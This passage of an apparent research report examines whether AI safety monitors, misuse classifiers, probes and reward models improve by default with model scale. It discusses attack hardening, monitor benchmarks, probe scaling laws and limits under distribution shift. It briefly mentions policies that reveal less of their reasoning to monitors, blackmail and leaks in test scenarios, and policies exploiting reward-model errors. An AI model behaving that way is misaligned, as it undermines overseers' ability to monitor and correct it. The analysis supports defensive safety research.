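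Model size helped classifiers resist attacks much more after hardening. FAR.AI's researchers started with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 successful or attempted attacks in each round. After ten rounds, in one test on film reviews, a stronger version of the attack still fooled smaller classifiers about half the time, but larger ones less than 20% of the time. Only the larger models gained much protection against a different kind of attack. Hardening may therefore work better on larger models, though they still need it.

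For monitors, the best available evidence comes from R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether they are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how R-Judge scores relate to general knowledge in 20 models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and at 0.49 with GPQA, a harder science test. The share of safe records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16 and 0.07 with the same tests.

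More knowledgeable models thus seem to be better monitors overall, but not necessarily because they raise fewer false alarms. Some of the gap between these correlations may come from how readily each model answers "unsafe" rather than from how well it tells safe records from unsafe ones. The sample is also small, and among the first nine models the correlation between MMLU and correctly passing safe records was 0.85.

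In the same study, models that knew more were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a policy's general quality and its safety. Both results fit Ren and colleagues' finding that judgement improves with capability more reliably than behaviour does.

### Scaling laws for safety probes

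Wu and Wei's probe scaling laws, published in October 2026, give a more precise estimate of default progress. To keep the probes from relying on keywords, Wu and Wei built pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the true statement names the branch of the military a man served in, and the false statement names a different branch.

With a million labels, the error of a probe that separates true from false statements fell from 0.18 on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. The results for seven sizes of Qwen2.5 closely follow the earlier formula for the error with unlimited labels, $E_N = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. Under this formula, doubling the policy's size cuts the error by about 14%, and halving the error would take a policy about 23 times as large.

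The error falls with model size at very different rates in different model families. Doubling the size multiplied the error by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. If those trends continued, halving the error would take a Qwen3.5 model about 6 times as large or a Ministral-3 model about 750 times as large.

Probes also need fewer labels on larger policies. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to the lowest error it could reach, while a probe on the largest needed 240. A safety team could therefore get better probes from its existing labels simply because the company has trained a larger policy.

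The laws can also be used to compare this default progress with deliberate work on probes. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a million labels, the predicted error is 0.077 for a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token, and 0.065 for a probe that reads every layer and scores every token. Switching to the better design reduces the error about as much as doubling the policy's size.

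Even the lowest of these errors may be too high for a probe to be used alone. In the earlier model of normally distributed scores, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an error of 0.18 corresponds to a recall of about 4% and an error of 0.056 to about 20%. The paired examples are deliberately difficult, so recall on ordinary traffic could be higher.

These laws apply only to familiar data, because Wu and Wei drew the training and test examples from the same datasets. For jailbreaks, they placed harmful and harmless requests inside 261 wrappers, such as role-play instructions. In a dataset of a million examples, each wrapper would appear nearly 4,000 times on average. The results are therefore little evidence about harmful requests in a new kind of wrapper.

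The laws predict $\mathcal{R}_P$, the error on familiar data, but not $\Delta$, the extra error under a shift. Suppose a shift adds 0.10 to the error whatever the policy's size. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest would then reduce the error on unfamiliar data from 0.28 to 0.156, a fall of 44%, compared with 69% on familiar data. The extra error might also shrink or grow with size. On the GENIES benchmark, larger reward models generalised better to very different subjects, but not on the tests for particular mistakes.

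A safety team that expects larger policies therefore has less reason to work on a probe's accuracy on familiar data, because much of that accuracy will come with scale anyway. No comparable scaling law covers unfamiliar attacks or changes in the policy's behaviour, so the team has more reason to study those.

### Added capability and default progress compared

Misuse classifiers are also likely to improve by default, since general language models did better than every specialised product on the BELLS benchmark. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning are less certain to improve by default, because a more capable policy may write down less of its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did. The table lists a judgement for each kind of overseeing model.

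| Overseeing model | Capability added to the policy | Improvement likely to come anyway | Improvement more likely to need deliberate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Possibly large, because it can supply a training signal for new tasks | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons | Resistance to a policy that exploits its errors, and judgement of agents' safety |
| Misuse classifier | Little, unless developers train the policy on its verdicts | Recognition of familiar kinds of harm | Recall on new attacks at a low false-positive rate |
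| Behavioural monitor | Little, unless developers train the policy on its verdicts | Recognition of unsafe actions in ordinary records, and probe accuracy on familiar data | Fewer false alarms, and recall after the policy changes |
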